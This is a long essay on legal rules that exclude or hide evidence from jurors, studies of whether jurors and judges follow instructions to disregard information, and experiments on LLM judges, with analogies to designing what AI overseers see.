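| Both | 0% | 0 + 40 = 40 |

If the juror can see all the evidence, she studies only the easy evidence and is wrong 30% of the time. If the judge excludes the easy evidence, the hard evidence is still worth studying, so she studies it and is wrong only 10% of the time. An overseer who has 15 minutes for each question is also tempted to rely on whatever is easiest to read.

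In this model, better evidence can lead to worse decisions, and so can a jury that is better at interpreting it. Suppose the easy evidence were weaker and showed only whether the speed was between 0 and 10. It would leave so much doubt that the juror would study the hard evidence as well, and she would never be wrong. Lester and colleagues concluded that general rules are unlikely to exclude the right items, because the choice depends on everything else in the case. They took this as an argument for giving judges wide discretion.

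Lester and colleagues also proved that exclusion can't improve the decision if every item makes the others more valuable, as a coded message and its key do, and if studying one item makes the next no harder to study. Exclusion becomes useful when items can replace one another, like a toll record and a parking ticket that both place a suspect in New York. Evidence from two competing sides is more likely to be of this kind, because each side hopes that jurors will accept its story and ignore the other. They offered this as a reason why, as the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška observed, only common-law systems exclude informative evidence for the sake of accuracy. AI debate also sets two sides against each other, so on this account exclusion suits it better than it suits a single adviser's report.

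*Statistical evidence and the problem of robust litigation* models a party that may know much more than its document shows, and jurors who have to interpret the party's decision to produce it. If the party's private knowledge is strong enough compared with what the document shows at face value, the document can mislead jurors, and a rule that excludes it can be justified.

Schrag and Scotchmer (1994), in *Crime and Prejudice*, considered character evidence with a different aim, deterring crime. They argued that jurors who think a wrongful conviction at least as bad as a wrongful acquittal will acquit more readily than is best for deterrence. Jurors prejudiced against habitual criminals are less troubled by convicting them wrongly, and can weaken deterrence by convicting too readily. A man with a record who expects to be convicted whether or not he commits another crime has less reason to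 refrain from it. That may justify hiding his record even if it is good evidence of guilt, but it doesn't show that hiding it makes the verdict more accurate.

### Critics of exclusion

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham devoted much of an 1827 treatise to attacking the exclusion of evidence, which he thought impaired the jury's deliberations. The economist Gordon Tullock suspected that fact-finders who ignore valid evidence are automatically somewhat wrong. This is true of an ideal Bayesian, but a juror who gives a defendant's prior conviction four times its proper weight can be more wrong with that evidence than without it.

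Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, made an objection that is harder to answer. In *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006), he argued that if courts want the truth, jurors should generally see all the reliable and relevant evidence. Judges who exclude an item as unfairly prejudicial have to estimate how strong it is and how strong jurors will think it is, and they have little basis for the second estimate. In the worked example, exclusion helps if jurors rate the item's strength at 6 and hurts if they rate it at 2, but no court measures their rating. Lester and colleagues raised the related problem of how to tell where sensible updating stops and bias begins. Their own model avoids this problem but still requires the judge to know how much effort each item will take.

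*The Case For Abolishing* (Goode, 2024) argues for ending the ban on character evidence in civil cases and cites respected twentieth-century commentators who made similar calls. The drafters of the federal rules rejected even a modest proposal to extend to civil cases two exceptions that criminal courts had long accepted. The survival of an exclusion rule is therefore weak evidence that it works, and designers who borrow such rules would need to test each one separately.

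### What jurors infer from a gap

Jurors know that some defendants have criminal records, so when nobody mentions a defendant's past, they can wonder why. The calculation above left this out by assuming that a juror who hears nothing about a past conviction doesn't consider the subject at all.

American defendants may offer evidence of their own good character. Suppose that half the defendants in some type of case have a criminal record, and that 80% of those without a record offer such evidence while those with a record never do. Out of 100 defendants, 60 would offer none, of whom 50 have a record and 10 don't. A juror who knew these figures would conclude that a defendant who offered no character evidence had a record with a probability of 50/60, or about 0.83. If every defendant without a record offered it, the juror could be certain that those who didn't had one.

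Jurors who guess that the defendant has a criminal record also have to guess what is in it. They may imagine a robbery when the real conviction was for shoplifting, in which case excluding the record harms the defendant it was supposed to protect. If the defendant testifies, the prosecutor can sometimes use his past convictions to attack his honesty. If he doesn't testify, to avoid this, the jurors may hold his silence against him.

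Gaps in the evidence can also mislead jurors in the defendant's favour. If the judge excludes a knife because the police found it illegally, the jurors may think the police never found a weapon, and count that against the prosecution. Jurors can allow for a gap only if they know something is missing and roughly why. Lester and colleagues assume in their model that jurors draw no conclusions from missing evidence, which makes exclusion look safer than it may be.

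Jurors still make assumptions about a person's character when evidence about it is excluded. *A New Baseline for Character Evidence* (2023) points out that the rules can shield a person from evidence that might undercut those assumptions. A well-dressed defendant with an impressive job, for example, may benefit if jurors assume he is honest and never hear about his frauds.

An overseer with partial context can guess what is missing in the same way. Someone asked about a tram line's maintenance costs may work out that a choice between transit designs depends on her answer. If she dislikes trams, withholding the context protects against her bias only to the extent that she fails to guess it.

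### The judge as gatekeeper

A judge has to look at evidence before excluding it, so the system protects the jury from misleading evidence by exposing the judge to it. When there is no jury, the same judge may read a confession, exclude it, and then have to decide the case as if it didn't exist. Jurors face a similar task when they have heard inadmissible evidence.

The gatekeeper can strongly influence the result. Suppose a case has three independent pieces of evidence. Two have likelihood ratios of 3 in favour of guilt, and the third, an alibi, has a ratio of 1/9. Starting from even odds, a juror who sees all three ends at a 0.5 probability of guilt. If the judge admits only the first two, she reaches 0.9, and if the judge admits only the alibi, she reaches 0.1. She reasons correctly each time and cannot tell whether the judge has excluded anything.

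Lester and colleagues assume that the judge wants exactly what society wants and chooses evidence only to make the decision more accurate. Their case for giving judges wide discretion over evidence depends on that assumption. American courts don't rely on it entirely. Lawyers for both sides argue over what the jury may hear, and a convicted defendant can appeal against the judge's rulings, but prosecutors can't appeal against an acquittal. The same questions about motive and supervision apply to whoever chooses what an AI overseer sees.

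### Russian jury trials

Russia abolished juries after the 1917 revolution and brought them back in 1993. In June 2018 it extended them to its district courts, where six jurors decide a case. *Coping with the undesired consequences of jury reform* (Skoblik, 2022) describes how the system responded. Juries in these courts acquitted 25.7% of the time in the second half of 2018 and 24.6% in 2019, while trials without a jury ended in acquittal 0.2% to 0.3% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because defendants must request a jury, and those who admit their guilt have less reason to. Investigators and prosecutors have a strong interest in convictions because acquittals count against them in the statistics that affect their pay and reputation.

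In both Russia and the United States, a judge decides without the jury present whether investigators obtained a confession legally. If an American judge admits the confession, the defendant can still tell the jurors not to believe it because the police beat him. In Russia, nobody may mention illegal investigation methods in front of the jurors, even if the jurors ask. The Russian code of criminal procedure contains only a few prohibitions like this, and most of the rest, including this one, come from rulings of the higher courts. Russia's Supreme Court has reasoned that how investigators conducted an interrogation is not a fact for the jury to decide.

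Excluding evidence can badly mislead an honest juror. Suppose that a voluntary confession has a likelihood ratio of 20, and that a confession under torture has a ratio of 1 because guilty and innocent people are equally likely to give one. A juror who starts from even odds and believes the confession was voluntary reaches a 0.95 probability of guilt. If she knew that torture had produced it, she would stay at 0.5. Excluding the evidence of torture causes her to give the confession too much weight, which is the mistake that Rule 403 exists to prevent.

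The judge also settles disputes about what the police did. In the trial that led to the European Court of Human Rights case *Sevastyanov v. Russia* (2010), a witness said in court that the police had pressured him into giving statements against the defendant. The judge looked into the claim, rejected it as unfounded, and allowed the earlier statements to be read to the jury.

Jurors have little chance of filling such gaps themselves. A juror with a question writes it down and gives it to the foreperson, who passes it to the judge. The judge reads it aloud, but may reword it or rule it irrelevant. Skoblik points out that nobody records the original wording, so an appeal court can't check what the juror wanted to know.

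These restrictions don't guarantee a conviction. In 2025 a jury in southern Russia acquitted Yevgeny Skidanov of murder after he had spent five and a half years in detention, as Caucasian Knot reported in *Yevgeny Skidanov released from SIZO after jury verdict* (2025). The day after his arrest, he had complained of electric shocks and suffocation, and a medical examination had confirmed his injuries. In May 2026 another jury in the region unanimously acquitted a pensioner, Viktor Krasnoborodko, who said he had confessed under torture. If the courts enforced the ban, neither jury heard these claims.

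But higher courts can overturn such verdicts. Of the 240 acquittals that Skoblik counted in district jury trials from mid-2018 to mid-2020, higher courts reversed 140, or 58%. In the first half of 2020 they reversed 50 out of 57. Reversals were also common before the reform. The Supreme Court reversed 46% of jury acquittals in 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Russia, Juries Must Try, Try Again*. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Guilty-oriented justice* (2023) reports that the reversal rate in 2022 was 61% for acquittals, compared with 35% for other verdicts.

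Excluding evidence can give prosecutors grounds to appeal an acquittal, and so can discussing excluded evidence in court. Five members of a group known as the Primorye Partisans were acquitted in July 2016. Prosecutors appealed on the ground that the judge had excluded evidence that might have influenced the jury, and Russia's Supreme Court ordered another trial, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russian Supreme Court Overturns Far East Partisans Acquittal* (2016). The court had earlier overturned the physicist Valentin Danilov's acquittal on spying charges, partly because people in court had discussed evidence that the judge had ruled inadmissible, according to Times Higher Education. Some defence lawyers have stopped asking judges to exclude illegally obtained evidence, because a successful request would give prosecutors a reason to appeal.

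The reversal figures don't show how many acquittals were overturned because of evidence rules. Courts most often cite formal violations, which can also concern jury selection or the list of questions given to jurors. Some of the overturned acquittals may also have been wrong. But a long list of forbidden subjects gives prosecutors many possible violations to find after an acquittal. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that higher courts in Spain overturn no more than 10% of acquittals.

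## Whether jurors understand and follow instructions

Courts can't always keep inadmissible evidence from jurors. Witnesses blurt things out and lawyers ask questions they shouldn't, so the judge has to rely on an instruction to disregard what was said. When evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, the judge gives a limiting instruction, which tells jurors to use it only for the permitted purpose. For example, jurors may use an old fraud conviction to help decide whether to believe a defendant's testimony, but not to conclude that he is the type of person who commits fraud.

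American courts presume that jurors obey such instructions, though many judges doubt it. Sklansky collects their comments in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*. Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson called the idea "unmitigated fiction". One court compared giving such an instruction to throwing a skunk into the jury box and telling the jurors not to smell it. The third premise of the argument from precedent holds only if the presumption is at least roughly true.

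Jurors can fail to follow an instruction because they don't understand it, don't want to obey it, or try to obey it and can't. Clearer wording may help jurors who misunderstand, and a good reason may persuade those who are unwilling. If jurors can't disregard information when told to, the only sure remedy is to keep it from them.

### Understanding the judge's directions

Cheryl Thomas of University College London studies real jurors at English courts. For *Are Juries Fair?*, a 2010 report for the Ministry of Justice, she showed the same recorded trial to 243 jurors on 23 juries at Winchester Crown Court, as Counsel's *The right direction* describes. The judge told them to decide whether the defendant had believed he needed to defend himself and whether he had used reasonable force. The jurors later had to pick out these two questions from a list of plausible alternatives. Some of them had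 also received a one-page summary of the directions. Solicitors Journal's *Young people the best at understanding judges* gives the results:

| Questions identified | Spoken directions only | With a written summary |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 31% | 48% |
| One | 48% | 36% |
| Neither | 21% | 16% |

Jurors were poor judges of their own understanding. Almost 70% said the directions were easy to understand, but only 31% of those jurors identified both questions, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. That was no better than the rate for the whole group.

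Thomas said the findings did not necessarily mean that juries were returning unjust verdicts. Jurors deliberate, and one who remembers the law can remind the others, whereas an overseer who answers alone has nobody to correct them. If each of twelve jurors independently had a 31% chance of knowing both questions, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did, but only a 5% chance that most did. At 48%, the chance of an informed majority rises to 33%. The written summary may therefore help a jury more than the individual figures suggest, if juries tend to follow their majority.

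Many experiments show that simpler wording and grammar also help jurors understand legal concepts. Most of this research is American, and *Can courts improve how they communicate with jurors in criminal trials?* (University of Glasgow School of Law, 2018) points out that American directions tend to be longer and more complex than Scottish ones, so they may have more room for improvement.

A judge can also give jurors a "route to verdict", a series of written questions that leads them through the law one step at a time. If the defendant admits striking the blow and claims self-defence, the route might be:

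1. Are you sure that he did not believe he needed to defend himself? If yes, find him guilty. If no, go to question 2.
2. Are you sure that he used more force than was reasonable? If yes, find him guilty. If no, find him not guilty.

A route to verdict resembles a special verdict, except that jurors announce only the result, not their answers. The Scottish Government's *Methods of Conveying Information to Jurors* (2018) reviewed international research on routes to verdict and seven other aids, including note-taking and trial transcripts. It found mixed evidence that written directions improve understanding. Routes to verdict seemed better at helping jurors apply the law correctly to the evidence, although there were fewer studies of them. The review also warned that jurors may ignore the route if the judge's spoken directions don't follow the same steps. Sood's mock jurors, by contrast, understood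 the law no better after answering a sequence of questions, so the benefit probably depends on how well the steps are written.

An instruction can also fail because jurors barely notice it. In one experiment reported in *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, the judge warned mock jurors about misinformation that might come up while they deliberated. When the jurors later summarised the judge's instructions in their own words, only 6.5% mentioned the warning. A quarter said they did not remember it, and the warning had no effect on their memory errors or their decisions.

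Overseers have an advantage over jurors, because a good sub-question asks one person about a single step, and that person doesn't have to remember an hour of legal directions. But whoever writes the question has to make it clear, and Thomas's results suggest that asking overseers whether they understood it would be a poor check.

### Evidence that jurors have already heard

Jurors often fail to follow an instruction to disregard evidence, even though it is easy to understand. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it favoured, and an instruction to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. This held whether the evidence helped the defence or the prosecution, according to a passage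 quoted in *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025). Jurors seemed more likely to comply when the judge explained the ruling. When a lawyer objected to evidence and the judge admitted it anyway, the dispute drew attention to the evidence and made it more influential.

Objections can have a similar effect even when they succeed. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes an early University of Chicago experiment, published in 1959, in which 30 mock juries heard a claim by a woman injured in a car crash. Juries that learned the other driver had no insurance awarded her an average of $33,000, and those that learned he was insured awarded $37,000. When a lawyer objected to the mention of insurance and the judge told the jury to disregard it, the average rose to $46,000. The researcher blamed the "fuss" over the insurance for drawing attention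 to it. With about ten juries in each group, the exact figures are unreliable, but several later studies also found that such instructions backfired.

In 1997 Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers tested whether the reason for excluding evidence affects how jurors treat it. Students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The case against him was weak, apart from a recorded phone call in which he incriminated himself.

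| What the students learned about the call | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
| The judge admitted it over an objection | 79% |
| The judge excluded it because the police had no warrant | 55% |
| The judge excluded it because the recording was inaudible | 24% |

The call raised the conviction rate by 55 percentage points when the judge admitted it. Excluding it as illegal removed 24 of those points, and excluding it as inaudible removed all of them. An unsuccessful objection makes evidence more influential, so the 79% conviction rate may be higher than it would have been if nobody had objected. In that case, the instruction about the warrant lowered the rate by less than 24 points.

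The inaudible recording does not show that jurors can ignore good evidence. If nobody can tell what the defendant said, the recording has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a juror who evaluates it properly gives it no weight. A recording made without a warrant is as informative as a legal one. Students told to disregard it might reasonably have thought that doing so would make their verdicts less accurate, and many of them did not disregard it.

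### Unwilling or unable

Jurors may use evidence they were told to disregard because they want to reach the right result. A juror who has heard a defendant incriminate himself may see no reason to acquit him just because the police made a mistake. This comes close to jury nullification, except that the jurors reject a rule of evidence rather than the law that defines the crime.

Jurors may also resent being told to ignore evidence. According to reactance theory, people try to reassert their freedom when they feel someone is restricting it, so a stern instruction can do more harm than a mild one. In a 1977 experiment by Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery, mock jurors ignored police testimony that the judge had ruled inadmissible, but not when the judge also admonished them to ignore it.

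Other explanations concern what people are able to do. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?* (Cope, 1988) reported on two studies in which jurors were willing to disregard evidence but could not. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that trying to suppress a thought can bring it to mind, because part of the mind has to keep checking for it. He and his colleagues told students not to think of a white bear, and the students reported thinking of one more than once a minute. When the students were later free to think about anything, they thought of bears more often than they would have without the earlier effort. The theory predicts a stronger effect when people are busy with other mental work, as jurors are during a long trial.

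Even a juror who stops thinking about excluded evidence may have already used it to interpret other evidence. Someone who hears a confession on the first day of a trial may see a nervous witness on the second day as an accomplice. If the judge then excludes the confession, the juror also has to reconsider the witness, but may not realise this. If jurors reason by building a story, as Pennington and Hastie found, it is hard to remove one piece without changing the rest.

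Lee Ross and colleagues showed that people can hold on to a conclusion after learning that the information behind it was false. They asked students to tell real suicide notes from fakes, then told some that they had done very well and others that they had done badly. The students later learned that all the notes were fake and that the scores meant nothing. Those with high scores still expected to do well at a real version of the task, and those with low scores still expected to do badly. Many had already found explanations for their scores. One student decided she was good at the task because she enjoyed the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself.

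In another experiment that Wistrich and colleagues describe, students rated how nice a teaching assistant was on a scale from one to ten. The average rating was 9.33 among students who had heard nothing bad about her and 6.58 among those who had heard a negative story. When the person who told the story then told students to disregard it because she shouldn't have repeated it, the average was 6.71, so the instruction removed only about 5% of the story's effect. When students learned that the story was about a different person, the average was 8.09, so the correction removed 55% of the effect. The correction worked better than the instruction to disregard, but students still rated the teaching assistant lower because of a story that wasn't about her.

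Jonathan Casper and colleagues found a similar effect of hindsight in mock lawsuits over illegal searches. What the police find doesn't affect whether the search was lawful, so jurors should ignore what was found when deciding how much the police owe the plaintiff. But the mock jurors awarded less when the search had turned up evidence of a crime.

### Attempts to make instructions work

Wistrich and colleagues concluded from earlier research that people are better at ignoring information if they don't need it to reach a decision, it isn't vivid or emotional, and they aren't mentally overloaded. Discrediting the information helps most. In a 1973 experiment, an inadmissible recording influenced verdicts despite an instruction to disregard it when the rest of the prosecution's case was weak, which is when a wrongful conviction is most likely. The recording made no difference when the rest of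 the case was strong.

Steven Fein and colleagues had more success in 1997 by having the defence lawyer question the prosecutor's motives for introducing the evidence. This made jurors suspicious, and their verdicts were similar to those of people who had never heard the evidence. In a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel, mock jurors disregarded a past conviction only when the judge gave no legal explanation for excluding it.

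Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested whether combining remedies would work better. Their participants read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. They also learned of an old conviction, which the judge told them to ignore. The researchers tried four additions to this instruction:

- Participants promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence.
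- They gave advice to help future jurors disregard it.
- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
- The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak.

In the first experiment, 322 people received different combinations of these additions. No single addition had a significant effect, but people who received all four acquitted the defendant 60% of the time, compared with 48% for people who received none. The effect of the full combination was the only significant one of the 15 the researchers tested. Even if none of the additions did anything, 15 independent tests would produce at least one significant result more than half the time, so the full combination needed a second test.

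The second experiment, with 624 new participants, compared four groups:

| What participants read | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the old conviction | 43.5% |
| The conviction, with no objection | 44.7% |
| The conviction and an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
| The conviction, the instruction and all four additions | 37.2% |

These rates did not differ significantly overall. The full package did significantly better than the instruction alone on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.049), but not on the usual two-tailed test (p = 0.098).

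A more basic problem is that learning about the old conviction barely changed the verdicts, so the remedies had almost no bias to remove. If the package does lower the conviction rate to 37.2%, it makes jurors more lenient than people who never heard about the conviction, which is different from helping them ignore it. Sandberg and colleagues considered their remedies promising but not ready for use in courts. Their participants spent about eight minutes on the case and did not deliberate, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the remedies would work on a real jury.

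### Sklansky's defence of instructions

Sklansky, a law professor, thinks lawyers are too quick to dismiss instructions. Judges usually ask jurors not to rely on something, and the law constantly expects the same of judges. Judges rarely ask jurors to forget it, which people can't do on command. Sklansky also thinks critics hold instructions to too high a standard. No other part of a jury trial works perfectly, so an instruction may be worth giving even if it only reduces the influence of bad evidence.

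The previous section's example of the past conviction supports him. A juror who overrated the conviction only slightly, as she might after an instruction, came closer to the correct probability of guilt than one who never heard about it. So when a rule exists to make verdicts more accurate, an instruction that only partly works can do better than complete exclusion. Such an instruction may also be enough when a rule exists to discourage illegal searches, since the police gain less from a search if jurors give its results less weight.

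This argument doesn't apply to every reason for restricting what overseers see. Low-bandwidth oversight is meant to protect people from messages that could corrupt them, and telling someone to disregard such a message after reading it would do little to protect them.

Sklansky also disputes the argument from stories. Jurors revise their account of the case when new evidence arrives, so he sees no reason in principle why they couldn't revise it to leave something out. They already decide what their story has to explain, and leave out irrelevant things such as the courtroom furniture. So jurors might be able to undo the effect of a piece of evidence, but the experiment with the teaching assistant suggests that they often do so incompletely.

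His main evidence is a list of 33 studies of mock jurors, in which some instructions worked, some had no effect, and some backfired. Few of the specific findings were repeated, even in studies with similar designs. In a 1994 study by Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer, an instruction to disregard police testimony worked fully for jurors who deliberated but only partly for those who decided alone. But Valerie Hans and Anthony Doob had found in the 1970s that deliberation made a past conviction more influential.

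Seven of the studies on Sklansky's list tested limiting instructions, which told jurors to use a past conviction only for a limited purpose, usually to judge whether someone was telling the truth. By Sklansky's own summaries, the instruction failed or backfired in all seven. Results for instructions to ignore evidence completely were much more mixed. It may be easier to ignore evidence than to use it for one question but not for a closely related one. A designer who wants an overseer to use a document only to check a date would probably do better to show the overseer only the date.

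The US Supreme Court has accepted that some evidence is so powerful that jurors may not follow instructions to ignore it or limit how they use it. It doesn't trust jurors to ignore a confession that a judge later rules inadmissible. When two defendants are tried together and one has confessed, it doesn't trust jurors to use the confession only against the defendant who made it. Sklansky agrees with the basic idea, but thinks courts have paid too little attention to which other kinds of evidence pose the same problem.

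### Professional judges

When judges have to ignore evidence they have excluded, they have some advantages over jurors: legal training, long practice and a better understanding of why the rules exist. But they also see more inadmissible evidence, usually decide alone, and may overestimate their ability to set it aside.

Wistrich and colleagues tested judges with hypothetical cases. The judges had difficulty ignoring a party's demand in settlement talks, a confidential lawyer-client conversation, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information the government had promised not to use at sentencing. Such information influenced judges even when they had just ruled it inadmissible, so legal training and a clear understanding of the rule were not enough to make them disregard it.

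The judges were better at ignoring a confession that the police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. Of those who had to ignore the confession, 20.7% convicted the defendant, compared with 17.7% of those who had never heard it, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures come from a blog post about the research, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011).

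Judges could also ignore what a search had found when deciding whether the police had enough grounds to search. Casper's mock jurors failed a similar task. Both of the judges' successes involve familiar constitutional protections for suspects, which judges may have settled habits for applying, but two cases are too few to establish that this is why they succeeded.

### AI judges told to ignore information

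Developers increasingly use language models to score the work of other models. These AI judges can serve as overseers, and researchers can test them thousands of times with and without a piece of information. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts also presented the answer as a revision, with an attempt number and a supposed score from an earlier evaluation. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the answer, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

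Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its ratings by an average of 0.71 points, and the share of answers it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Both are older models, and the size of the effect varied so much between models that it may be different in newer ones.

The researchers then used a single summarisation task to test telling GPT-4.1 to disregard any earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. This information lowered its rating by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. The warning did stop the size of the earlier score from affecting the new rating, which had otherwise risen by about 0.27 for each extra point on the earlier score.

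The same warning worked on a different task. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing campaign messages into three categories according to whether they complied with the rules. When the prompt included a wrong label from an earlier evaluation, its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommended removing irrelevant information where possible and testing any warning on the specific model and task.

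A warning can also tell a judge why a source is unreliable. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked AI judges to check whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw descriptions of the old and new documents, and sometimes a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the wrong citations, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, so it listed the old document as still in force.

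| AI judge | Errors caught without the record | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When the prompt warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of the catches they had lost, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. Gemma recovered at most 5 of the 13 it had lost. False alarms also returned, because the judges went back to comparing the documents themselves and sometimes mistook an update for a replacement. As with Kassin and Sommers's inaudible recording, the warning gave the judges a reason to doubt the source, so they could trust the record less without having to ignore something they still believed.

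Another experiment seems to show that AI models are better than human judges at ignoring information. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The defendant had helped an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether he could be guilty without specifically directing his help towards the crimes. In some versions he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in others he showed no remorse and mocked the court. The precedent supported upholding the conviction in half of the versions and overturning it in the rest.

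GPT-4o followed the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. Law students behaved similarly. The federal judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, compared with 40% of the judges. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Only about eight judges saw each version, and Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence about the defendant's intentions. Many other models gave largely similar results to GPT-4o's.

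The experiments on earlier scores and on sympathy involved different tasks. An earlier score is another evaluator's answer to the same question the AI judge faces, and would normally deserve some weight. The defendant's remorse had little bearing on whether he had directed his help towards particular crimes. GPT-4o also had a precedent to follow, and nobody told it to disregard his character. Its result therefore shows that sympathy had little influence on it, but does not show that it can disregard an influence when told to.

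A scale from 0 to 5 can reveal shifts in a judge's opinion that are too small to change a decision to uphold or overturn a conviction. When the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs, which left little room to detect an effect of sympathy.

AI overseers who check one another's work are more likely to see an earlier answer than to encounter a sympathetic defendant, so the experiment with scores is more relevant to them. A designer can delete the earlier answer from the prompt before the next overseer reads it, but a judge can't erase testimony the jury has already heard.

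## Hiding the consequences of the answer

A court can also hide the consequences of a verdict from jurors. This is one form of blindfolding, a term that also covers hiding facts about the case. Unlike the evidence that exclusion rules remove, the sentence for burglary has no bearing on who broke into a house. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so jurors lose no evidence when the court hides it. But a juror who knows the sentence may choose her answer to get the result she wants.

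### What American courts hide

American judges usually don't let civil jurors hear whether the defendant has insurance, how the parties will pay their lawyers, or whether another defendant has already settled. Each of these facts can tempt a juror to adjust the award. For example, a juror who wants an injured man to keep $60,000 after his lawyer takes a third has to award $90,000.

Jurors are especially tempted to adjust their answer when a small change in it has a large effect. In many states, a plaintiff who bears most of the blame for an accident gets nothing. If he lost $100,000 and the jury puts 49% of the blame on him, he receives $51,000. At 51% he receives nothing, so jurors who know the rule and pity him have a reason to stop at 49%. How much to tell jurors about such effects is among the most disputed questions in American procedure, according to Leibman, Bennett and Fetter in *The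 Effect of Lifting the Blindfold from Civil Juries Charged with Apportioning*.

The leading decision for federal criminal trials is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shannon v. United States* (1994). Terry Shannon, on trial for illegally possessing a gun, pleaded insanity. He wanted the judge to tell the jurors that if they accepted the plea, he would go to a secure hospital rather than walk free. The Court held, seven to two, that federal judges generally don't have to give this instruction. It reasoned that jurors who play no part in sentencing should ignore the sentence, and that hearing about it distracts them from the facts. It allowed an exception where the judge needs to correct a misstatement, such as a prosecutor saying in front of the jury that the defendant will go free.

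Even if no prosecutor suggests it, jurors may believe that an insanity verdict would set the defendant free, and convict a man they think insane to keep him off the streets. The majority replied that the truth might not reassure them, because federal law requires a hearing within 40 days of an insanity verdict, and a juror who learned this might convict to rule out an early release.

### When juries knew the penalty

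Eighteenth-century English jurors often knew what punishment a conviction would bring. A person could hang for stealing a sheep or a handkerchief, but juries spared many defendants by convicting them of a lesser offence, according to Digital Panopticon's *Punishments, 1780-1925*. For several kinds of theft, the penalty depended on the value of the goods, and the jury decided the value. Stealing 40 shillings' worth of goods from a house carried the death penalty, so a jury could spare the defendant by valuing the goods at 39 shillings.

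The lawyer and reformer Samuel Romilly later drew attention to the case of Elizabeth Hobbs, who in 1732 admitted stealing money from a house. She had taken 44 shillings in silver and several gold coins worth even more. The jury convicted her but valued all the money at 39 shillings. Jurors might honestly disagree about the price of a piece of lace, but not about the value of 44 shillings. The jurist William Blackstone called verdicts of this kind "pious perjury".

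A single case can't show how often penalties changed verdicts. Comparing crimes with different penalties doesn't help much either, because a murder trial differs from a pickpocketing trial in many other ways. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) instead uses the records of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, to study times when the penalty for the same crime suddenly changed.

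Their first natural experiment was the abolition of the death penalty, which Parliament carried out one offence at a time. Shoplifting stopped being a capital crime in 1820, housebreaking in 1833, burglary and robbery in 1837, and rape in 1841. Each time, Bindler and Hjalmarsson compared the change in convictions for that offence with the change for offences whose status stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that altered all trials alike, such as the arrival of a professional police force. Using about 105,000 cases from 1803 to 1871, Bindler and Hjalmarsson estimated these effects:

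| Outcome | Change after abolition, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | +7.6 |
| Guilty of the original charge | +15.9 |
| Guilty only of a lesser charge, among those convicted | −15.3 |
| Jury recommended mercy, among those convicted | −6.0 |

The first estimate is the least certain. Its p-value is 0.047 by the usual method but 0.113 by a method better suited to data with only 25 groups of offences. The other three are statistically significant by both methods.

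How juries avoided the death penalty depended on the offence. According to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), convictions for violent and sexual crimes rose by 22 percentage points, or 37%, after abolition. Most of these crimes had no lesser charge, so a jury that wanted to save the defendant had to acquit. For property crimes, Hjalmarsson explained on Probable Causation's *Episode 31* (2020), the overall conviction rate barely moved, but convictions on the original charge rose by 21%. Juries had already been convicting thieves, but often of stealing less than they actually stole. Among people accused of violent crimes, abolition raised the conviction rate more for women (30 percentage points) than for men (18).

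Bindler and Hjalmarsson checked whether the cases themselves had changed, for example because victims brought stronger evidence once a conviction no longer meant death. They found no jump in the number of cases. They also searched the trial reports for words such as "witness" and "police" and found no sign of better evidence after the reforms, though counting words is a crude measure of that.

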